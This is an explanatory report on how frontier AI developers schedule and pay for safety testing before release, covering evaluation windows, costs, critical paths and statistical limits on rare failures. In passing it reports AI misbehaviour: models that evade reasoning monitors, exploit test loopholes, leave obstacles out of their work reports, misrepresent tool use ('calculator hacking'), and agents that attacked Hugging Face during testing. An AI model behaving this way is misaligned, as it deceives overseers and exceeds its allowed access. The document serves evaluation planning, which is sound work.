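# Speed, safety testing and cost in rapid AI release schedules

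## What happens between training a model and releasing it

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. The leading developers now release new models every few weeks or months. After a model's main training ends, the developer has to choose which version to sell, do safety testing to find out whether it can cause serious harm or behaves in unwanted ways, build protections and write up the results before customers can use it. The release schedule sets the dates for final training, safety testing, protections, documentation and launch, and the launch date often determines how much time there is for safety testing.

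### From pre-training to launch

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. The developer then trains it further by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding it for solving problems and teaching it to refuse some requests. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that gains in ability come increasingly from this later training. A developer can produce a noticeably better model without repeating pre-training, so it can release a new version soon after the last.

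During further training, the developer saves many versions of the model, called checkpoints, and later releases one of them. Testers may have worked with a different checkpoint. Strictly, a test result holds only for the checkpoint tested, since even a little more training can change what a model can do and what it refuses.

Staff may use a checkpoint well before the public does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on internal deployment and another in which the company forecasts misbehaviour by simulating employees' traffic to Codex, its coding agent. Internal use therefore provides evidence, but it also carries risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous abilities, has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High may not launch until safeguards, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access, sufficiently reduce the risk.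 A model at Critical must also have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to launch it.

Testers then examine what the model can do and how it tends to behave. Capability tests check whether it can, for example, break into computers or help make a biological weapon. They depend on elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or further training. Weak elicitation produces false negatives, results that miss a dangerous capability or behaviour the model has. Behaviour tests check, for instance, whether the model respects a warning or how honestly it deals with a user when its search tool is broken. Bengio and colleagues warn that both kinds of test have become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test.

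Other testers attack the model's safeguards with jailbreaks (prompts that bypass its refusals) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in a web page or file that the model will read). External evaluators, such as government institutes or non-profits, may repeat some of this work. For GPT-6 Astra, they included the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The time an evaluator has with a model before release is called the evaluation window.

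OpenAI puts its test results into a Capabilities Report, which covers whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, which covers how well the protections work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and advises the company's leadership, as OpenAI explained when it revised its framework. The leadership can reject that advice, and a board committee has oversight. The public sees a system card, the developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A safety case would go further, giving a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

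In a staged release, the developer first opens the model to a small group, then widens access as evidence comes in. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. After launch, the developer monitors the model and may return to an earlier stage based on what it finds.

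This account relies mainly on OpenAI's documents, which describe the order of steps most clearly. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated comparable safety frameworks in 2025, but most such commitments remain voluntary. Even the firmer ones allow some flexibility. The Decoder reported that OpenAI reserves the option to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar protections.

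### Which stages must wait

Some steps must happen in order, since testers cannot attack a filter until it exists. Much of the other work can run in parallel.

| Stage | Has to wait for | Can overlap with |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The end of pre-training | Early capability tests, design of safeguards |
| Choice of checkpoint | Several candidates to compare | Internal use |
| Internal use | A working checkpoint, plus safeguards if the model may be at Critical | Nearly everything before launch |
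| Capability and behaviour tests | A checkpoint close to the final one | Construction of safeguards |
| Attempts to break safeguards | Safeguards in roughly their launch form | External evaluation |
| External evaluation | Access from the developer | The developer's own tests and fixes |
| System card | Final results, though drafting can start early | Late testing |
| Launch | Review of capabilities and safeguards, then a decision | Nothing that could still change the decision |
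| Public monitoring | Launch | Work on the next model |

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a biological-misuse assessment of a model that OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated launch candidates on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November.

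SecureBio tested several variants of one checkpoint. One had no biological safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model knew. Another kept the refusals the model had learned in training but lacked the classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous biological content. Others had the full protections that customers would get. In a test about evading screening, the variant that lacked only the classifiers rarely refused requests, although comparable versions of earlier models had refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant, which refused every request. The variants with full protections had refused throughout, so the fix restored the model's own refusals as a backup to protections that already worked.

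Overlap helped here, because if SecureBio had waited for the November candidates, it would have started eleven days before launch instead of twenty-two. But the candidates changed during testing, and the evaluators had only a week between receiving the updated versions and reporting on them. A perfect score on the test that exposed the fault is also weaker evidence than a perfect score on a new test would be. SecureBio is only one evaluator and tested for one kind of risk, so its dates are little evidence of when OpenAI ran its own tests.

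### Time, cost and quality

Project managers describe such trade-offs with a triangle whose corners are time, cost and quality. Improving one puts pressure on another unless something else changes, such as the tools or the amount of work. The popular version is "good, fast, cheap: choose two". The engineer Martin Barnes drew the triangle for a course in 1969, though the idea is older.

The time an AI release takes is the span from a promising checkpoint to launch. Its cost covers testers, computing power and outside contracts. The cost of delay is what a developer, its users or society loses for each week a release slips. A developer that wants to test faster can hire more people or drop some tests. Better tools can ease the conflict between speed, safety testing and cost. The Decoder reported that OpenAI wants automated tests that keep up with frequent updates, supplemented by deeper reviews.

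Spending more money does not always shorten testing, however. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a coding benchmark in which models can work alone for weeks, rebuilding real programs from scratch. Adding a second team of testers would not shorten any of those runs.

The triangle has a more serious weakness, which is that quality is hard to measure and problems with it show up late. A manager who drops a week of testing sees the earlier date and the smaller bill at once, but whatever that week would have uncovered stays hidden until a user, an attacker or a later tester finds it, if anyone ever does. Once a company has fixed both the date and the budget, quality can therefore fall without anyone noticing.

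"Quality" also covers both how useful a product is and how safe it is, and the two can move in opposite directions. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. It gained five points on the Intelligence Index, a composite of ability tests, at a 20% lower price, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), though the lower price doesn't show what the testing cost OpenAI. The safety results were mixed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter commentary by Zvi, quotes OpenAI's summary, which says that the company adjusted the refusals of GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol after it saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance", and that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written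 reasoning. But it did about as well as the old model on most tests of agreement with its developer's intentions, and OpenAI said that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. These results don't establish that haste caused the regressions, but they do mean that a rising capability score is no evidence about safety.

Even product quality is hard to measure. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from her workplace, the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of its employees. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their benchmark but still judged it bad at software engineering. If a developer misjudges how useful a model is, feedback from thousands of customers will eventually correct the mistake. Developers get less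 of that feedback about safety, because the failures that matter most are rare and attackers have no reason to report them.

### How fast releases come

Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index and has measured how long each leading model held the top score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Seventeen later models had taken the lead by June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days.

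The count somewhat overstates the rivalry. Epoch treats any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader, and acknowledges that some leads would last longer if only statistically significant differences counted. Some changes also happen within one company, as when OpenAI's o1 overtook its o1-mini after 96 days. Small differences can also keep a model out of the lead. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, scored 161.00, which was 0.29 below GPT-5.5 Pro and far less than the uncertainty in either score.

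Release dates point the same way, even without an index. On Epoch's list, OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in 259 days with four numbered versions in between, an average of one release every 52 days. Anthropic's gaps between Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 were 73, 70 and 42 days. Smaller updates add to the testers' work, and one in October 2026 came with its own safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

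The pace has held since June. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on its release on 9 November, 67 days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, which had held the record at 169. GPT-6.2 Astra matched that score eight days later, according to Zvi in *AI #195*. Outside reviewers struggle to keep up. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon about two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, before anyone outside the company could use it, and Zvi complained in *AI #192* that the news had largely invalidated his reading of Argon's safety documents.

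A short lead puts pressure on testing. If a rival's next model will arrive on a given day regardless, each week a developer adds before its own launch takes a week off its time in the lead. SecureBio's 22 days with GPT-6.2 Astra equal almost half the median lead. Some of that testing ran alongside other work, so it probably delayed the release by much less than 22 days, and possibly not at all.

### When a release is rushed

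A release is rushed when the developer sets the date first and then cuts testing to meet it. Software teams often fix a date on purpose and drop whatever can't be finished in time. This is reasonable for features, because users can see that a feature is missing and the team can add it in the next version, but users can't see that a safety test was skipped.

Short testing alone does not make a release rushed. Two weeks may be enough for a small change to a model that testers know well, while three months may be too little for a model with new abilities. It depends on whether the developer changed the date or the test plan when the two conflicted, which outsiders can seldom see. OpenAI was under commercial pressure when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, for example. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) placed the launch days before Anthropic's stock-market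 debut, during a fierce contest for business customers. But the same report noted that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope. Outsiders cannot say whether the GPT-6.2 Astra release was rushed without knowing when OpenAI settled on 17 November and what it would have done if SecureBio's second round of testing had gone badly.

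Anyone who plans or judges such a schedule faces three questions. Can a programme be fast, safe and cheap at once, and if not, which of the three is sacrificed? How should the choice of date change when nobody knows how likely or how severe the harm is? What happened, in AI and in older industries, when a deadline cut testing short?

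## Estimating how long safety testing takes and what it costs

The time, staff and computing that safety testing needs partly determine whether a release programme can be fast, safe and cheap at once. A planner can work out most of these needs before anyone picks a launch date. As in ordinary engineering projects, the planner lists the risks, chooses tests for each, notes what each test has to wait for, and adds up the time along the longest chain of dependent tests.

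### From a list of risks to a shortest schedule

OpenAI's framework tracks risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up their own improvement. The European Union has its own list of risks in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary rulebook. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model among its main risks in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. A model that acts on its own can also do damage that no user asked for, so OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would obey instructions that testers had planted on a message board.

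Each risk needs tests, and each test needs a threshold, set in advance, that would change a decision. OpenAI ran four tests of whether Astra could help a novice create a known biological threat. Astra passed the threshold on three of them, and OpenAI treated the model as High. OpenAI also said that two of the four tests may be saturated, meaning that strong models now routinely pass them, and that it may retire them. A planner should make such decisions between releases, because a test with a predictable result takes days without affecting any decision.

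Engineers need days for elicitation before a test can begin, and a schedule that shows only the test runs leaves those days out. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarises Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code, which requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods and match them both to what a plausible attacker could do and to how customers will use the model. Signatories may have to write scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and act over many steps) or allow the model more computing per answer.

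The planner then works out the order. For every task:

earliest finish = the task's own duration + the latest finish among the tasks it waits for

The earliest date the last task can finish determines the shortest possible schedule. Project managers call the chain of tasks that sets this date the critical path. Every other task has slack, which is the number of days it can slip without delaying the launch. Spending more therefore shortens the schedule only if it speeds up tasks on the critical path, and only until another chain becomes the longest.

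The bill has three parts, which are staff time, outside contracts and computing. For computing:

cost = test items × attempts per item × versions of the model × cost per attempt

These factors multiply quickly. A benchmark run that costs $3,000 once costs $45,000 if the testers want five attempts on each of three versions.

### How long each kind of test takes

Running an automated question set is quick. The sets OpenAI used to test GPT-6.2 Astra on biology are small, with 322 questions on virology, 108 on errors in published laboratory protocols and 60 on practical knowledge that people usually gain only by working in a lab. SecureBio took four days to send preliminary findings on Astra, which is a fair allowance for an evaluator whose tests already exist.

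Making the question set and measuring how well people do on it take much longer. SecureBio recruited 36 virologists to answer its questions, and OpenAI used 19 scientists with doctorates for the protocol set. The same questions and human scores can then be used for many models. Refusals can still make a model's score hard to interpret during a release. Astra scored 63% on the know-how set, or 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, and the pass mark was 80%. A developer in that position has to prepare a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or accept a range of possible scores that includes the pass mark.

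Agent tasks, which give the model a computer and a goal and score what it does over many steps, take far longer. The UK's AI Security Institute completed four non-agent evaluations of how easily a monitor could follow Astra's reasoning, but couldn't complete the agent versions. It attributed the limited depth of its analysis to limited testing time. It also found that up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning failed to arrive on long simulated cyberattacks, a fault that would slow any tester.

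Reading the records adds more time. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that checking only the final result can miss a huge mistake along the way (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). OpenAI's simulation of its employees' Codex traffic covered more than 54,000 tasks, too many for any team of people to read the records in full.

Agent tests also need a sealed environment, or sandbox. OpenAI tightened its controls on evaluations after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and it later paused any Astra work that didn't meet its new safeguards. Planners should therefore schedule the sandbox setup to finish before the agent tests start.

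Developers use both people and machines to try to break safeguards. Gray Swan, a testing company, ran 1,810 stored prompt injections and estimated that an attacker with 15 tries would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Stored attacks run quickly, but people are better at finding new ones. Successful attacks slow the schedule because engineers must fix the fault and testers must then attack again. There was no time for that second round with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's cyber safeguards, but the UK institute was unable to check the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

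The slowest tests are trials with human participants, which compare people who have the model with people who don't, for example novices doing laboratory work. Recruitment, safety approval, laboratory work and scoring all depend on people, so more computing won't speed them up. OpenAI drew on earlier laboratory trials in its assessment of Astra and classed the model as High as a precaution, adding that further trials might change that conclusion. When a trial can't fit into the release schedule, it is reasonable for the developer to assume the worse result, add the safeguards and let the trial finish later. The drawback is that customers may get more refusals than the evidence turns out to justify.

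The days in this table are planning estimates for a team whose tests already exist.

| Kind of test | Working days | Largest cost | Slow step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated question sets | 2–4 | Experts who write the questions and set the pass mark | Writing a new set |
| Agent tasks | 10–20 | Computing and engineers | Building the environment, then reading long records |
| Attempts to break safeguards | 5–10 per round | Specialist attackers | The fix and the second round |
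| Trials with human participants | 40 or more | Participants, laboratory space, supervisors | Recruitment and hands-on work |

### Why the computing bill rises

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated what benchmarks cost to run between April 2024 and November 2025. They counted the tokens (fragments of words) that each model used and multiplied them by the lowest market price. The price of reaching any given score fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year. But the price of running the top-scoring model rose by a factor of three to eighteen a year, because the best models are larger and write out much longer reasoning before they answer. Safety testers pay the rising price because they have to test the newest model.

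The type of test makes an even larger difference. One pass through GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, cost about eight cents for a typical model among those offering the best value. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, some runs cost thousands of dollars. Gundlach and colleagues also cite OpenAI's o3, which on its high setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle on the ARC-AGI test, or $300,000 for one attempt at 100 puzzles.

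If growth of three to eighteen times a year continues, the cost of the same tests will rise by 16% to 47% between releases seven weeks apart. I would not put much weight on the exact range, because the software benchmark supplied only 21 price points from 19 models and its average cost stayed roughly flat. But the data leave out the newer agent benchmarks with very long tasks, which Gundlach and colleagues describe as becoming prohibitively expensive. Market prices also overstate what a developer pays to run its own model, though an outside evaluator may have to pay them in full unless the developer provides free access.

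Falling prices do help in one respect, because engineers can build and debug a test on an older model for very little money and switch to the candidate only once the test works.

### How long outside evaluators get

According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had one week to test each of two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week for Sonnet 4.5. Under Appendix 3.4 of the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most kinds of risk and test. That is at least four calendar weeks, more than half of the seven weeks that a leading model typically keeps its lead.

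Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators who have one to three weeks can find mostly obvious weaknesses. They can try standard prompts, public benchmarks and known attacks, but they usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one to the model or rerun one that failed. With more time, they can do all of this and repeat tests often enough to trust the results.

The argument assumes that staffing stays constant, so that more days mean more expert hours. A larger team could probably do some of a four-week job in two weeks, but it couldn't compress the steps that depend on each other, such as running a test and then repairing it if it fails. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge an objection to long windows, which is that the model may change so much during the 20 days that the evaluators end up with results for a version nobody will use.

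The 20-day rule has limited force. The Code is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Signatories can also skip outside evaluation if they show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that they could not appoint a qualified evaluator, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* article on Kris Yotam's wiki. The exemption for similar models could cover many of the small updates now released between major versions.

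By autumn 2026, at least one evaluator, SecureBio, had 16 working days with GPT-6.2 Astra, about three times the 2025 window but still fewer than 20. The UK institute's unfinished work on Astra two months earlier suggests that progress has been uneven.

Governments have also added steps before release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which companies can voluntarily give the US government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration finalised the details in August but had still not published them as of 10 September (CBS News, 2026). Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold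 new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) attributes this account to Politico's unnamed sources, and neither company had confirmed it when the article appeared.

If that order becomes the rule, a full 30-day US review followed by 20 business days in Britain would take 58 days, nine more than the typical seven-week lead. A developer under that pressure would probably shorten or drop one of the reviews. Testing in both countries at once would take about a month.

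As the last step before putting a model on the market, signatories of the EU Code must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model and its risks, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They also have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure once they know, or have reason to suspect, that their model caused it. Some safety staff therefore have to stay on call after launch, so a planner can't assign the whole safety team to the next model.

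### What the evaluators can see

Evaluators can learn more in the same amount of time if they can look inside the model. Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels and match them to three standards of "appropriate" access in the Code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Window | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | Ask questions and read answers and written reasoning; use versions without refusals; switch filters off | Outline of the training data, system prompt, list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
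| AL2 ("grey-box") | Also train the model further, and see the probability it gives each possible next word | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | Large gains in ability |
| AL3 ("white-box") | Also inspect and change the model's internal states | Also full internal reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days | Models whose launch depends on the result |

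At AL1, evaluators have to sample the model's answers, and may need thousands of tries to see a dangerous answer that it gives once in a thousand. At AL2 they can read the probability of an answer directly and get a steadier estimate from fewer tries, so deeper access makes up for some lost time. They can also train the model on their own examples, which may bring out abilities that refusals had hidden. At AL3 they can look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. Researchers have shown that such methods are useful on models anyone can download, but when Charnock and colleagues wrote, outside evaluators had not tried them on a closed commercial model.

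Deeper access may let evaluators work out parts of a model's design from word probabilities, and a leaked record of successful attacks would help real attackers. The developer also needs staff to set up accounts, agree terms and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage these risks with confidentiality agreements, restricted connections and a dedicated contact person, and that AL2 is already feasible. AL2 does seem feasible, since companies have already offered most of its components separately. The staff cost is harder to judge, and Charnock and colleagues give no figure for it.

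One form of access cannot fully replace another. Evaluators will struggle to find a hidden trigger by asking a model questions, even if they know everything about its training data, and a team with five days can make little use of a large file of documents. The access levels are an interpretation of a loosely worded Code, based on public information about what companies allow, but they make comparison easier. The one-week windows of 2025 were too short to meet AL1. SecureBio's access to GPT-6.2 Astra resembled AL1, but its window was four days too short.

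### What public institutes can afford

The US government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year. The UK institute's budget is around $80 million, according to the Associated Press. A single test of one model, with 100 agent tasks run five times each at $3,000 per attempt, would cost $1.5 million. That is 15% of the US centre's annual funding and about 2% of the UK institute's.

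Developers may give institutes free use of their models, which would remove much of that cost. But they can't supply independent staff, and the US centre is short of leadership as well as funds. It lost one director within days of hiring him in April 2026 and the next after a few months, and it has stopped publishing its research. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. If the centre does the testing that the White House wants to come first, the poorer of the two institutes will test models before the richer one.

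### A schedule worked in full

In this example, a developer hopes to sell a checkpoint of a new flagship model that is clearly more capable than its last. Its tests already exist. It has run a trial with human participants on the previous model and will assume the worse result for this one. The durations and staffing below are assumptions in line with the cases above, and a real planner would replace them with records from earlier releases. Day 0 is the morning the checkpoint becomes available.

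| Task | Waits for | Working days | Staff-days | Earliest start and finish | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare test versions and outside access | Checkpoint | 2 | 6 | 0–2 | 0 |
| Automated question sets | Test versions | 3 | 6 | 2–5 | 17 |
| Elicitation for agent tasks | Test versions | 6 | 36 | 2–8 | 6 |
| Agent tasks | Elicitation | 8 | 32 | 8–16 | 6 |
| Build safeguards | Test versions | 10 | 80 | 2–12 | 5 |
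| Attack safeguards | Safeguards | 5 | 30 | 12–17 | 5 |
| External evaluation | Test versions and access | 20 | 120 | 2–22 | 0 |
| Fix faults | All tests above | 3 | 24 | 22–25 | 0 |
| Retest | Fixes | 5 | 30 | 25–30 | 0 |
| Finish system card and EU report | Retest | 2 | 8 | 30–32 | 0 |
| Safety review and decision | Documents | 2 | 10 | 32–34 | 0 |

The shortest schedule is 34 working days, just under seven weeks. The external evaluators get the launch safeguards on day 12 and have the remaining ten days of their window to attack them. The critical path consists of the external evaluation, the fixes, the retest and the paperwork.

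The work takes 382 staff-days, which at an assumed $2,000 a day comes to $764,000. Computing adds $270,000, assuming six agent benchmarks at $3,000 a run, with five attempts on each of three versions. The total is a little over $1 million, not counting the cost of writing the tests. Staff account for most of it this year. If computing costs tripled by next year, the low end of what Gundlach and colleagues measured for top models, computing would cost $810,000, more than staff.

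Suppose the date must move earlier. The 20-day external window is the obvious target because it is by far the longest task. This table shows how various changes affect the whole schedule.

| Change | Working days to a decision |
|---|---|
| None | 34 |
| Halve the time for agent tasks | 34 |
| Cut the external window to 5 days | 29 |
| Fix and retest faults during the external window | 29 |
| Run a 40-day human trial on this model | 54 |
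| Finish a 30-day US review before the external window opens | 55 |

Adding computing or staff for agent tasks would not shorten the schedule, because those tasks have six days of slack. Cutting the external window from 20 days to five saves only five days, because the developer still has to build its safeguards and attack them, which takes until day 17. A window of 20 business days covers four weeks of a seven-week lead, but in this schedule it delays the launch by one week, because the developer's own work would fill the other three anyway.

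The developer can save the same week by paying for fixes and retests during the evaluation window. The evaluators report faults as they find them, as SecureBio did after four days, and engineers return corrected versions while the window is still open. Only the last findings are left for the three days after it closes. Keeping eight engineers free for all 20 days adds at most 160 staff-days, or about $320,000. Cutting the window would reach the same launch date and save money, but it could reduce safety because the external evaluators would lose three weeks with the model. Once the developer has saved that week, the safeguards chain and the external evaluation are equally long, so launching any sooner would require shortening both. Embedding evaluators in the company or testing earlier checkpoints might do this, but both have drawbacks.

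The result depends on how new the model is. For a minor update, old safeguards carry over and the agent tasks need little adaptation. If elicitation, agent tasks, safeguards and attacks on them all finish by day 8, the full schedule still takes 34 days, but a schedule with a five-day external window takes only 20. The external window adds almost three weeks to the full schedule, so the incentive to cut it is strongest for the small, frequent releases that outsiders are least likely to examine closely.

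## Working out what a short test can rule out

Before a test for bad behaviour starts, a planner who knows the number of trials can work out the most that a perfect result, meaning no failures, could show. A short formula turns the number of trials into an upper limit on how often the model fails.

### Counting clean trials

Suppose a model fails at some unknown rate p, and testers run n independent trials, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. Each trial passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want to know how large p could be before a clean series would be surprising. If they count anything with less than a 5% chance as surprising, the limit lies where

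(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug-safety staff use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, and regulators require it, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The failure rate is usually said to be below 3/n "with 95% confidence", which means that if the true rate were above that limit, n tests without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

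Three thousand clean trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 in 1,000. If customers hold 10 million conversations with the model, that rate would produce 10,000 failures. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to 1 in a million takes about 3 million clean trials.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures at that rate in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
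| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. Automated trials can run in parallel, so the main obstacle to lowering the limits is cost. At an assumed $1 a trial, 3,000 trials would cost $3,000 and 3 million would cost $3 million.

One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or roughly 1 in 630 for 3,000 trials. Developers usually respond to a serious failure by changing the model, which restarts the count because the earlier clean trials tested a different version.

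By the same arithmetic, if a model misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing the problem altogether. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day.

### Why the real limit is looser

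The formula assumes that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports no harm. AI testers mostly use another model as a grader, and graders miss some failures. If the grader catches a share s of real failures, the limit becomes 3/(n × s). With a grader that catches 60% of failures, 3,000 trials with no detected failures rule out rates above 1 in 600.

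The trials are also rarely independent. Testers often write a few hundred prompts and run each one several times. If 3,000 trials consist of 300 prompts run ten times each, and the ten attempts at a prompt always come out the same way, the testers have only 300 independent results and the limit is 1 in 100. Usually the limit falls between that and the 1 in 1,000 that 3,000 independent trials would give. For the same money, new prompts tighten the limit more than repeats do.

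Test prompts also differ from what customers type, and the limit applies only to the kind of prompt that testers sampled. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, and the estimates varied substantially with the source of the prompts. A test can overstate or understate the rate in ordinary use. Developers often choose prompts that have caused trouble before, which makes the rate look higher than it is.

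Some users look for failures. If each attempt to get round a model's refusals has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts will succeed at least once about 63% of the time, and an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better. A limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate may be good enough for harmless mistakes, but it is almost worthless for deliberate misuse, where the number of attempts a skilled attacker needs is a more useful measure.

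### Replaying real conversations

A developer can reduce the mismatch between test prompts and real ones by testing on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. Automated graders counted the misbehaviour in these replies, and the researchers used the resulting rate to forecast the rate after launch.

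OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tests forecasts of misbehaviour made by replaying conversations. It used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the actual rates. Across the releases, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, the replays were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual prompts.

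Replays did not beat the simplest forecast, which is that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. They came closer in 11 of 20 categories but were no better on average, partly because many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the replay had matched the product perfectly.

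Even a perfect replay of old conversations can miss rare failures. OpenAI says that its method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Old conversations also don't show what customers will try once a model has new abilities. The ChatGPT forecasts left out business customers and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues replayed coding agents separately, using about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI's own employees and a second model that imitated the tools. When another model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

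Outside evaluators can't see a developer's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An evaluator with a week could use this method to get a cheap, rough estimate of common faults, at least for chat. Williams and colleagues say agents would need a separate check.

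### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Several research groups have tried to rule out failure rates lower than a short test normally can by getting more information from each trial. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use the probability that a query produces a bad answer, which carries more information than whether a single answer passes or fails. If a model refuses a query 998 times out of 1,000, that probability is about 0.2%. They call this the elicitation probability, and they found that the largest value in a set of queries rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows.

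The rule comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. If p is the elicitation probability of the worst query in a set, then −ln p shrinks by about the same factor each time the set becomes ten times larger. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 works 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 works 1% of the time, so −ln p falls by one third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Another fall of one third gives 3.07 at 10,000 queries, or a probability of 4.6%. The forecast is 13% at 100,000 queries and 26% at a million. At that scale, some customer's query will probably work about one time in four, even though nothing in the 1,000-query test worked more than 1% of the time.

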